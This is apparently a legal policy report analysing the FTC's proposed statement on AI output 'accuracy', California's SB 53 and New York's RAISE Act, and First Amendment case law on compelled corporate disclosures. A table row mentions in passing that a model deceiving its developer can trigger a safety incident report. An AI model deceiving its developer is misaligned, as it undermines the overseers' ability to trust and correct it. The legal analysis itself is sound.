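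The FTC's main state example is again Colorado. Two weeks after the release, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the regulations at the centre of the federal criticism had already been repealed. The FTC addressed the change in a footnote, writing that the revised law "poses many of the same concerns". According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC objects that an AI company could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product, and might change outputs to reduce that risk.

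This objection describes pressure to alter outputs, but the order's category covers laws that "require" an alteration. A company worried about liability may have other ways to reduce it, such as restricting which customers can use a product. If Commerce adopted the FTC's approach, it would stretch "require" to cover laws that merely make an alteration attractive.

The statement also mentions California, but this does not help classify SB 53. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), the FTC repeats the White House fact sheet's complaint about rules to "censor outputs", but SB 53 contains no such rules. ICLE objects that the FTC did not analyse the relevant state laws or explain how they might force a company to deceive anyone.

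### What the FTC's critics answered

Many of the comments dispute the FTC's account of what consumers expect. The privacy group EPIC argued in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that a reasonable consumer expects companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. On that view, a system that complies with Colorado's act behaves as its users expect, so the deception claim fails at the second step. EPIC added that algorithmic discrimination is itself probably an unfair practice under the FTC Act, and cited the FTC's action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition.

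In a narrower objection, Sayyed, a former FTC official, wrote that the 90 per cent figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but it does not show what they believe about a developer's training goals. They might well expect a system to balance accuracy against safety and legality.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) explains why there is no unaltered output to compare with. Initial training teaches a model statistical patterns in text. Developers then train it further, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it can hold a conversation and follow instructions. Each stage involves choices about which answers are better, and a model without the further training is unsuitable for many tasks. The three groups accept that an individual fact in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but they say a model's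 behaviour as a whole cannot be called "accurate", any more than a search engine's algorithm can.

Despite that criticism, a law could still fit the category if it made a chatbot replace a correct fact with a wrong one, because that would alter a truthful output no matter how the developer had trained the chatbot.

The First Amendment objections start from the idea that AI answers are usually speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, wrote that most AI answers are non-commercial speech, which the FTC has never policed for accuracy. They noted that in 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not do so without evaluating the news itself. The ACLU (2026) argued that the First Amendment protects the specifications developers write for their models, but distinguished non-expressive uses, such as cyberattacks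 or critical decisions about employment and housing. That distinction would separate most of what Colorado regulated from a chatbot's answer to a question.

On preemption, Sayyed pointed out that under the FTC's own theory, a company could obey both Colorado's law and the FTC Act by changing its system to satisfy Colorado and telling users that it had done so. There would be no deception, so the laws would not conflict. ICLE wrote that it knew of no state AI law that made complying with the FTC Act impossible. This seems right for an ordinary disclosure, although Arnold & Porter noted that the FTC could argue that such laws are an obstacle to the federal act's purpose, since they push companies towards changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

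The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agreed with the FTC that state bills of this kind would shape AI outputs in ways that violate free speech rights, but questioned the authority the FTC invoked. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), co-signed by eight other civil rights organizations, urged the FTC to withdraw its statement.

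The Federal Register lists the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, with no effective date. Comments closed on 31 July 2026, and no final version appears to have been published. Even a final statement would describe how the FTC intends to enforce the FTC Act. It would not bind the Commerce Department or decide whether a state law is valid.

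### Four questions for classifying a duty

The order's wording, read with the Colorado dispute, suggests four questions to ask about any state duty:

- Outputs: does the duty attach to what a model produces, or to something the company writes or does?
- Content: does the law dictate what an output contains, or penalize the company because of what it contains?
- Truth: was the output that the law displaced true?
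- Compulsion: does the law compel the change, or does the developer choose it?

A duty belongs in this category only if it applies to a model's outputs, controls their content, replaces true content and leaves the developer no real choice. Under the narrow reading, the replacement must also be false.

Colorado's original act is a useful comparison because it comes close to requiring models to alter truthful outputs. It penalized patterns in AI systems' results across groups, which is at least an indirect control on content. Whether a developer would be altering truthful outputs depends on whether the particular model was accurate before the change. It is also arguable whether the act compelled such a change. "Reasonable care" leaves a developer some choice of method, but if an accurate model keeps producing an unlawful disparity, changing its results may be the only method that works. A fair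 reviewer could list the original act in this category, but only after finding a realistic case in which a developer would have to replace accurate results.

### The duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

For most duties in the two acts, the answer to the question about outputs is no, so the other three questions do not need to be asked. The table lists every duty in both acts and its closest connection to what a model produces.

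| Duty | Closest connection with outputs | Does it attach to outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework; publish and justify changes | The framework may describe limits on a model's answers | No: it attaches to a company document |
| Follow the framework | A commitment may limit a model's answers | Only if the developer has made such a commitment |
| Publish a basic transparency report | The report lists the types of output and any restrictions on use | No: it describes the model as it is |
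| Add summaries of risk assessments | Tests may examine a model's answers | No: the developer reports results and need not change the model |
| Send summaries on internal use | As above | No |
| Report critical safety incidents; give 24-hour notice of danger | A model's deception of its developer can trigger a report | No: the duty is to report what happened |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | A chatbot may answer questions about its developer's safety work | Probably not |
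| Explain redactions | None | No |
| Protect whistleblowers, notify employees of their rights and run a reporting channel (SB 53 only) | None | No |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs (RAISE Act only) | A large developer that does neither may not operate its model in New York | No: the condition does not depend on what the model produces |

Requiring a developer to publish test results does not require it to change its model's outputs. A company that has to publish an embarrassing result may train its next model to be more cautious, and that model may then withhold some true answers. This probably does happen, but the developer chooses how to respond and could publish the result without changing anything. If that kind of influence counted, any law requiring a safety report would fall within the category, and the word "require" would be redundant.

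The ban on false statements is a slightly harder case. It covers only the developer's own statements, but Szóka and colleagues argue that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking. If a court agreed, the ban could apply to a chatbot's answer about its maker's safety testing. Even then, it would almost never require the developer to alter a truthful answer, because it applies only to materially false or misleading statements. A literally true answer can mislead by leaving something out, and the developer might then have to change it, but adding the missing fact would make the answer more truthful.

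### A promise to refuse questions about pathogens

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that its model will refuse detailed questions about making a pathogen more transmissible, but the model answers one correctly. Both acts require the developer to follow its framework, so a state attorney general could seek a civil penalty.

If the developer promises in its framework only to train the model to refuse, one correct answer does not necessarily break that promise. But if the developer promises that the model will always refuse, the state would be seeking money because the model gave a truthful answer.

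The duty to follow the framework now covers outputs, and the content of a true answer triggers the penalty. A critic can add that the laws influenced the developer's promise. Both define catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a biological weapon and require a framework to cover mitigations. A developer whose model can answer advanced biology questions would find it awkward to publish a framework that omitted them.

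The laws' defenders have three replies, which are not equally good.

One reply is that the state doesn't dictate what a model says. Neither act requires a model to refuse any request, whether about pathogens or anything else. A developer could instead check users' identities, monitor accounts or limit access to the model, and describe those measures in its framework. It could even write that it applies no mitigation for some risk, if that were true. The framework would look bad, but the acts set no minimum standard. This reply is strong against the claim that the state ordered the refusal, but less complete on the penalty, because once a developer has promised that its model will refuse, the state can penalize it for a particular answer that breaks the promise.

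The developer can also revise its framework to remove the promise. That protects future answers but does not excuse one that broke the promise while it was in force. A company might hesitate to announce that its model will now answer questions about dangerous pathogens, but embarrassment is not a legal prohibition, and neither act lets the state veto the revision.

The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991). Two newspapers had promised to keep a source's name confidential and then printed it. The name was accurate, but the Court let the source seek damages under a general state rule on broken promises, and described the restriction on publishing the truth as self-imposed. The case partly helps the states, but no statute had required the newspapers to write down promises about what they would publish, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers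 to have a framework and follow it.

The remaining reply is that a refusal is not a falsehood. This settles the matter on the narrow reading, because a model that declines to answer tells the user nothing untrue. The reply is weak on the broad reading, because the user is still deprived of a true answer. The FTC's example of a model that avoids political topics supports the same conclusion. Sayyed argued that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal "has been steered away from her objective" just as much as one who receives an answer shaped by an undisclosed equity goal. He thought the FTC's exemptions might be sensible policy but could not find a basis for them in the law of deception.

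Footnote 40 might not cover the pathogen refusal anyway. Speech integral to a crime is unprotected, so refusing to help someone planning an attack would probably be covered, but refusing to give a student the same facts might not be. PPC Land noted that the FTC did not define where routine safety training ends and ideological steering begins, so it is unclear how the pathogen refusal would be classified.

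But under the FTC's theory, only undisclosed steering is deceptive, and both acts require the developer to publish its framework. The transparency report must also state any general restrictions on the model's use. The FTC wants a disclosure that users will notice, and a long safety document on a company's website may be too obscure to satisfy it. The developer may therefore need to put a notice in the product as well, which neither act prevents. Arnold & Porter similarly wrote of state laws in general that transparency and risk management requirements can arguably coexist with truthful disclosures to users.

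The pathogen example therefore falls outside the category mainly because the order covers laws that require a developer to alter truthful outputs, while California and New York only require it to keep a promise that it was free not to make. Commerce could list either act on this ground only by treating the enforcement of a voluntary commitment as a requirement to make it. That argument isn't frivolous, given how loosely the FTC has treated pressure from Colorado's law, but it is a weak basis for listing a whole statute when none of the other duties fit the category.

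The answer could change if an attorney general treated a framework as deficient for not promising refusals, or if legislators made particular refusals mandatory. The developer would then no longer choose what to promise, and the only remaining defence of the laws would be that a refusal is not false.

### The deployment ban in the original RAISE Act

New York's original act banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have made the question harder to answer, because the legislature had set the standard and a developer could not escape it by revising its own policy.

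If a model's accurate answers would have helped someone build a biological weapon, and this made the risk of releasing the model unreasonable, the developer would have had to reduce the risk or keep the model off the market. Training the model to refuse such questions would have been an obvious way to reduce the risk, but the model would then have withheld true answers. Although the ban applied to the release of a model rather than to individual answers, the content of those answers could have decided whether the release was legal.

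Even so, the developer could have chosen another method, such as giving only vetted researchers access, if that reduced the risk enough. On the narrow reading, the ban would have fallen outside the category because it did not require a model to produce a falsehood. On the broad reading, Commerce would have had a reasonable argument for listing the act where refusals were the only practical way to make a model safe enough to release. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and, with it, the basis for that argument. The court-ordered limits on deployment in the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 could revive that argument.

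## How courts decide whether a compelled disclosure violates the First Amendment

A judge reviewing a disclosure law usually asks first whether the required statement is commercial speech. If it isn't, the law normally has to survive strict scrutiny, and few laws do. For commercial speech, the judge applies one of two less demanding tests, *Zauderer* if the statement is factual and uncontroversial and *Central Hudson* otherwise. Anyone applying the order's compelled-disclosure category therefore has to predict whether a court would treat the required statement as commercial speech and, if so, which of the two tests it would use.

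The Ninth Circuit has decided most of the cases that matter for California. In November 2026, it ruled on the state's climate reporting laws and heard argument in *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to the state's training-data law, AB 2013. New York is in the Second Circuit, which has its own precedents.

### Why a true statement can still be a problem

In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had reached the charities. The figure was accurate, and many donors would have wanted it, but the Court reasoned that making people say something they would otherwise leave out changes the content of their speech, whether they must state a fact or an opinion.

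The Court added that North Carolina could publish the figures itself, using financial forms that fundraisers already had to file with the state. The Court assumed those filings were lawful, which helps states that want companies to report to officials, but nobody in the case had challenged the filing requirement.

### Is the statement commercial speech?

The Supreme Court's narrowest definition of commercial speech covers only speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction", such as a price advertisement. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Court also used a wider definition, which covers expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience.

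Many statements fall between an advertisement and an essay. For those, courts use three factors from *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a condom maker's pamphlets on sexually transmitted disease:

- whether the statement is an advertisement
- whether it refers to a particular product
- whether the speaker has an economic motive for making it.

No single factor is decisive, but a statement with all three is very likely commercial.

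The *Bolger* factors fit mandatory reports badly because the Court designed them for things that companies choose to say. A company that files a report because the law requires it is not advertising, and its only motive is to avoid a penalty. Applied literally, the factors would make almost every mandatory report non-commercial, including some that courts have long accepted, such as the financial statements that listed companies give investors. Judges therefore also look at how closely the information relates to a sale or an investment. The Ninth Circuit's recent cases differ mainly in how close a connection the judges found.

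### The three tests

The government has the burden of justifying the law under all three tests.

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels non-commercial speech | A compelling interest, and a law narrowly tailored to it, with no less restrictive way to achieve the same end |
| *Central Hudson* | The law regulates commercial speech that *Zauderer* does not cover | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances, with no more regulation of speech than necessary |
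| *Zauderer* | The law compels a commercial disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable relation to a legitimate state interest, and a disclosure that is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome |

Laws subject to **strict scrutiny** almost always fail in the Supreme Court. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court said it had only once held, in a First Amendment case, that a law triggered strict scrutiny and survived it. That law banned material support for foreign terrorist organizations. Lower courts have upheld laws under strict scrutiny a little more often. Adam Winkler's *Fatal in Theory and Strict in Fact* (2006), a study of federal decisions from 1990 to 2003, found that about 22 per cent of laws survived strict scrutiny in free speech cases.

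In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, a case that did not involve disclosure, Judge Richard Tallman (2026) wrote for a panel that kept California's SB 399 on hold. The law barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's religious or political views. The panel found it content-based because it applied only when an employer discussed particular topics, and concluded that California's wish to protect a "captive audience" of workers did not justify it.

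The ***Central Hudson*** test has less predictable results. In the original case, the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on promotional advertising by electric utilities. The Court later relaxed the test's final element, so a state now needs a reasonable fit between the law and its purpose, not the least restrictive option. Even so, states lost most of the commercial speech cases it decided under the test from the mid-1990s onwards. One of the few laws to survive was a Florida rule that made lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims. Those cases concerned limits on advertising, however, and a law that requires companies to disclose information may be easier to defend than one that suppresses it.

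States defending disclosure laws hope courts will apply the ***Zauderer*** test. In that 1985 case, Ohio disciplined a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement to disclose those costs because an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding accurate information about his own terms. It used the same approach in *Milavetz v. United States* (2010) to uphold required disclosures in advertisements for bankruptcy services. Courts uphold most laws once they decide that *Zauderer* applies, so the parties mainly dispute whether it does.

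Courts sometimes rule against a compelled disclosure without deciding whether it is accurate. San Francisco wanted health warnings to fill at least 20 per cent of advertisements for sugary drinks. In 2019 an enlarged panel of the Ninth Circuit found this unduly burdensome under *Zauderer*, because the city's own evidence suggested that a warning half that size would work.

Both the original *Zauderer* decision and *Milavetz* concerned disclosures meant to prevent deception. The Ninth Circuit accepts other purposes too, such as public health.

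### How *NIFLA* narrowed "uncontroversial"

In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Supreme Court considered two accurate notices that California required from pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed clinics had to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to state that they were not licensed medical facilities.

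The Court ruled for the centres by five votes to four. It refused to apply *Zauderer* to the licensed clinics' notice for two reasons. The notice described services the state offered, not the clinics' own, and it mentioned abortion, which the Court called "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". After this decision, a state could no longer argue that a disclosure was uncontroversial just because nobody disputed its accuracy.

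The notice unlicensed centres had to give was about the centres themselves, but it failed even if *Zauderer* applied. California had only a hypothetical reason to think that women were mistaking these centres for licensed clinics. The notice was also a heavy burden, because a billboard with a two-word slogan might have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

The majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. It did not explain what counts as controversial. *Climate Change Disclosures After NIFLA*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum, lists the possible readings: the term might cover every political controversy, ideological and scientific disagreements, or any subject on which people hold opposing views.

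On the broadest of those readings of *NIFLA*, *Zauderer* would apply to few disclosure laws, because legislators rarely require disclosures on subjects that nobody disputes. On a narrow reading, *NIFLA* protects speakers from having to promote something they exist to oppose. The Ninth Circuit soon had to choose between these readings.

### Warnings about phones, food and weedkiller

Berkeley, California, required mobile phone shops to give customers a notice about radiation. The notice said that phones must meet federal exposure guidelines, that a customer who carried a connected phone in a pocket might exceed those guidelines, and that the manual explained safe use. Shops could display it as a poster or hand it out, and could add their own comments.

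The Ninth Circuit upheld the ordinance in 2017. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *NIFLA*, and in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) the same panel reached the same result. It applied *Zauderer* because each sentence in the notice was true and the notice concerned the product on sale. The judges declined to treat a factual statement as controversial just because someone could connect it with a controversial issue, such as whether phone radiation is dangerous. As they read *NIFLA*, the clinics had won because California made them take sides in a heated political dispute, in a way that conflicted with their mission.

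Judge Michelle Friedland dissented in part because she thought an ordinary customer would read the notice as a warning that keeping a phone in a pocket was unsafe, which Berkeley had not tried to prove. Her objection is a good one, since true sentences can together leave a false impression. In 2020, a district court blocked the ordinance for a different reason, finding that federal telecommunications rules preempted it.

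The next two cases arose from Proposition 65, a California law that requires businesses to warn consumers about chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. One such chemical, acrylamide, forms naturally when people fry, roast or bake starchy foods. In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Council for Education and Research on Toxics* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped new lawsuits to enforce the acrylamide warning on food.

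The warning failed *Zauderer* in part because the court found it controversial, since scientists disagreed over whether acrylamide in food causes cancer in people. It was also misleading because "known" had a special meaning under the statute, and shoppers would take it to mean that the matter was settled. Businesses could in theory write a more careful warning, but private groups might then sue them for departing from the state's wording. The court counted that risk as part of the burden.

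A similar problem arose with glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency called it probably carcinogenic, which triggered the Proposition 65 warning, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. California offered to let sellers use a longer warning that described both positions. In *NAWG v. Bonta* (2023), Judge Consuelo Callahan's majority opinion rejected every version of the warning, over Judge Mary Schroeder's dissent. The majority reasoned that even the longer version conveyed the state's message that glyphosate might be dangerous, which most of the scientific evidence did not support.

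The majority ruled out *Zauderer* and applied *Central Hudson*, but the warning failed that test too. The warning did little to advance California's interest in public health because its claim was doubtful, and the state could have publicized its own view without making sellers do it.

Berkeley won even though phone radiation was also controversial, because a customer could check its claim about exceeding federal guidelines without deciding whether radiation is harmful. The Proposition 65 warnings lost because they asserted or implied the disputed claim itself. This suggests checking whether people on both sides of the public argument could accept a required factual disclosure as true.

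### Reports that ask companies for their views

The Ninth Circuit never reached *Zauderer* or *Central Hudson* in two cases from 2024, because it found that California was compelling non-commercial speech.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned AB 587, which required large social media companies to send the state attorney general a report twice a year for him to publish. Each company had to state whether and how it defined hate speech or racism, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and what it did about posts in those categories. It also had to provide statistics, such as how many posts it had flagged.

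The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and upheld the law, reasoning that the reports would contain factual information about existing policies. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that the reports were not advertisements, that companies had no particular economic motive to write them, and that they went beyond the terms on which a company offered its service. The court also reasoned that a company reveals an opinion on a contested political subject when it explains what it considers hate speech.

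California's interest in transparency did not satisfy strict scrutiny because a narrower law could have served it. The judges suggested requiring a company to disclose whether it moderated certain kinds of speech without having to define them, or to release a sample of removed posts without having to explain the removals. The court did not hold that either version would be constitutional. In February 2025, California settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed reporting requirements.

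AB 587's defenders reasonably argued that a company could truthfully report that it had no definition of racism, and that the law did not force it to adopt one. The court did not fully answer this argument and gave it little weight, because it saw the state as choosing politically charged headings and requiring companies to explain themselves under each.

*NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided less than three weeks before *X Corp.*, concerned the impact assessments required by California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. Before offering a new feature that children were likely to use, a business had to assess whether the feature could expose them to harmful or potentially harmful content, then write a plan with a timeline for reducing any risks it found.

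The court objected that the code required businesses to give the state their opinion on whether content might harm children, and that it then required them to act on that opinion, in effect recruiting them to censor speech for California. Keeping the assessments confidential did not solve the problem, because the First Amendment limits what a government can make people say to officials as well as to the public. The code also failed strict scrutiny, because California could have encouraged companies to offer voluntary content filters, educated parents and children, or enforced its existing criminal laws.

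The court wrote that a law requiring businesses to measure certain risks from their services and disclose them to the government might raise no First Amendment problem. The code failed because the risk it covered was that children would see speech the state disfavoured. The passage is useful to states, but the court committed itself to little by writing "might".

### California's climate reports

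*Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, No. 25-5327, decided on 9 November 2026, is especially useful because the Ninth Circuit applied different tests to different parts of the same reporting scheme. Governor Newsom signed California's two climate disclosure laws in 2023. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to block them.

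SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions if they do business in California. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the three categories:

- **Scope 1**: emissions from sources that the company owns or directly controls
- **Scope 2**: emissions from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that it buys and uses
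- **Scope 3**: other indirect emissions from sources it does not own or control, such as its suppliers and customers.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covered about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

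The trial judge, Otis Wright, found that both laws regulated commercial speech and refused to block either. On appeal, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in its *Opening Brief* (2025) that neither law regulated commercial speech and that both had to pass strict scrutiny. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice defended both laws under *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, a brief filed by a non-party to advise the court. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the majority, accepted neither side's position in full.

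The majority classified Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions" (quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). It compared them to product warnings for investors, since high emissions may indicate a greater risk of poor returns. It also distinguished recent cases that had applied strict scrutiny, because SB 253 did not make a company accept blame, attach moral significance to its emissions or endorse California's climate policy.

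The majority then applied *Central Hudson*, without deciding whether the easier *Zauderer* test was available. It found that California had substantial interests in giving investors accurate data and reducing emissions, and that the reports directly advanced both. On emissions, it relied on studies that found reductions of about 7 to 8 per cent under similar mandatory reporting. The court rejected the Chamber's arguments that California should have limited the law to public companies or produced its own estimates.

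California lost on its third interest, preventing misleading speech. According to Morrison Foerster, the state had argued that some companies misled consumers by advertising their environmental commitments. The majority found no evidence that companies routinely misled people when they talked about climate change. It added that a company's use of environmental branding while lobbying against climate legislation is not inherently misleading. A state that defends a disclosure law as a way to prevent deception therefore needs evidence of deception, even under intermediate scrutiny.

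The majority found Scope 3 reports too remote from a company's own operations and capital transactions to be commercial speech, because they concern "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain", so it applied strict scrutiny. A company would have to collect the data from its suppliers and customers or estimate it from industry averages, and the majority thought neither method accurate enough to justify the requirement. It also considered the connection between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions too weak. California had offered no relevant evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

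The majority wrote that the state could instead have encouraged voluntary reports or generated its own estimates. Yet it had just refused to hold the possibility of state estimates against California on Scopes 1 and 2. The commercial speech ruling partly explains the difference, because strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive option and *Central Hudson* does not.

SB 261's climate-risk reports failed for a different reason, even though they concerned each company's own business. The majority held that the law compelled non-commercial speech because it required "subjective ideological assessments" and made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". A company would have to predict future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and then say how climate change should affect its strategy. Morrison Foerster says the court contrasted reporting past emissions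 with expressing value-laden judgements on a politically contested subject, within a framework prescribed by the state.

Applying strict scrutiny, the majority found that California could have offered incentives for voluntary disclosure. It could have cut emissions by regulating them directly. Direct regulation would probably have cost many companies far more than writing a report, but the test measures the burden on speech, not on business.

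The reasoning on SB 261 is the part of the opinion most likely to threaten laws that require companies to assess risks, including SB 53, but it is unclear which feature of SB 261 was decisive. If prediction alone made a report non-commercial, the filings in which listed companies tell investors about risks that may never materialize would be in doubt too. The majority emphasized ideology, political dispute and a state framework, which suggests that it objected to the combination, but later courts could stress any one of them.

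Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the panel's result and dissented from the rest. According to WilmerHale, a petition for rehearing by a larger panel was generally due around 23 November. The Climate Litigation Database's page for *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* listed no such petition as of 18 November, and on 23 November The Dispute Index still described a rehearing as something either side might request.

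Judge Wright must now decide whether SB 253 can operate without the Scope 3 requirement. If he finds that it cannot, California may also lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports, even though the Ninth Circuit found them likely constitutional.

### *xAI v. Bonta* and the training-data law

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. A developer that makes a generative AI system available to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data it used to develop the system. The law covers free and paid systems released or substantially modified since the start of 2022, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defence systems. The summary must include:

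- the sources or owners of the data sets
- how the data sets further the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether the data sets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
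- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- when the data was collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used the data sets
- whether the system used, or still uses, synthetic data.

xAI sued in late December 2025 and asked the federal court in Los Angeles for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. On the speech claim, he held that the summaries were commercial speech and applied *Central Hudson*. xAI also raised trade-secret and vagueness claims, which depend on other parts of the Constitution.

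The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591). In July, California asked the court to affirm, arguing that the law advanced "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute supported the state in an amicus brief filed on 22 July. According to its summary in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argued that AI companies control information about how their systems work, and that transparency laws let people make informed choices as consumers and citizens. It therefore urged courts to apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The institute argued that AB 2013 should survive under that standard because it informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

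Notably, a free speech organization took this side. Its position would help states well beyond this case, because under a relaxed standard for accurate product information, fewer disclosure laws would have to meet *Central Hudson*. But to apply that standard, a court would still have to find that the information is factual and about a product, and states lost *X Corp.* and part of *Sanchez* on those points.

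The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and does not appear to have published a decision as of early December. Published Ninth Circuit opinions bind later three-judge panels, so the panel must follow *Sanchez* unless a larger panel or the Supreme Court displaces it.

*Sanchez* seems to help California. A training-data summary describes what went into the developer's own product, so it is closer to a Scope 1 report or an ingredient list than to an essay on climate policy. An outsider with access to the records could check the answers to most of the items. None of the items requires a developer to say whether its data is biased, fair or dangerous.

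xAI has better arguments on a few of the items. Whether a data set includes copyrighted material can be a difficult legal question when a developer has collected billions of web pages, and the answer may be evidence in a lawsuit against the company. The sources of training data are also outside the developer's business in one sense, since other people wrote the material. That resembles the third-party problem in Scope 3, though only loosely, because the developer itself chose and used the data.

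A developer could also argue that selecting training data is an expressive choice, like an editor's choice of articles, and that publishing the selection invites political pressure. *X Corp.* gives that argument some support. But AB 587 required companies to answer questions about particular controversies named in the law, whereas AB 2013 requires every developer to answer the same neutral questions. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that distinction, the remaining dispute will be whether information posted on a website, away from any advertisement or sale, is close enough to a commercial transaction.

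### How final these rulings are

Courts made most of these decisions before trial. To get a preliminary injunction, a company must show, among other things, that it is likely to win. In a speech case, once the company makes a plausible claim that the law infringes its rights, the government has to show that the law is probably justified. The judge predicts the outcome from a limited record, and either side can bring better evidence later.

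| Case | What the law compelled | Test the court applied | Result on the First Amendment | Final judgment under review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NIFLA* (2018) | Notices in pregnancy centres | None settled: the notices failed even the easier tests | Likely invalid | No |
| *CTIA* (2019) | Phone radiation notice | *Zauderer* | Likely valid | No |
| Acrylamide (2022) | Cancer warning on food | *Zauderer* | Likely invalid | No |
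| *NAWG* (2023) | Cancer warning for glyphosate | *Central Hudson* | Invalid | Yes |
| *NetChoice* (2024) | Assessments of risks to children | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid | No |
| *X Corp.* (2024) | Reports on content moderation | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid | No |
| *Sanchez* (2026), Scopes 1 and 2 | A company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | *Central Hudson* | Likely valid | No |
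| *Sanchez* (2026), Scope 3 | Emissions by suppliers, customers and others | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid | No |
| *Sanchez* (2026), SB 261 | Climate-risk reports | Strict scrutiny | Likely invalid | No |
| *xAI* (2026), district court | Training-data summary | *Central Hudson* | Injunction refused | No |

The executive order's test is whether a disclosure "would violate" the Constitution, a firmer conclusion than most of these courts reached. Preliminary rulings are still the best available guide to final ones, particularly when the judges relied on the wording of the statute. Where they relied on a lack of evidence, as in *Sanchez* on whether Scope 3 reports reduce emissions, a state may be able to supply that evidence at trial. More evidence would help less in defending SB 261, because the court objected to the kind of statement the law required.

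## Applying the First Amendment tests to SB 53

California can probably defend most of SB 53's disclosure duties, though some are much safer than others. The facts a developer publishes about a released model are close to a product label. The frontier AI framework is harder to classify, because it describes the developer's own policies under headings the state chose. The summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments are the most vulnerable to challenge, because they resemble the climate-risk reports the Ninth Circuit rejected in *Sanchez*. The defense of reports that only officials see depends partly on a different line of cases.

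No court appears to have ruled on a First Amendment challenge to SB 53 as of early December 2026, so this section's conclusions are predictions. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, June 2026) discusses SB 53 alongside the training-data law, AB 2013. It advises legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, connect each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Sanchez*, five months later, made the first and third recommendations more important.

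### Facts about a released model

Every frontier developer must publish seven items with a new model, including the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses. Someone choosing between two models would want most of this information, and developers usually put it on a product page anyway.

The closest precedent is Judge Bernal's March 2026 ruling on AB 2013. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, he started from strict scrutiny, which Ninth Circuit precedent requires for a compelled public disclosure unless it is commercial speech. He then found that the training-data summaries probably were commercial speech, because they helped people compare models on the market and so related to an "actual or potential" transaction. That reasoning applies even more strongly to a list of supported languages than to a description of training data.

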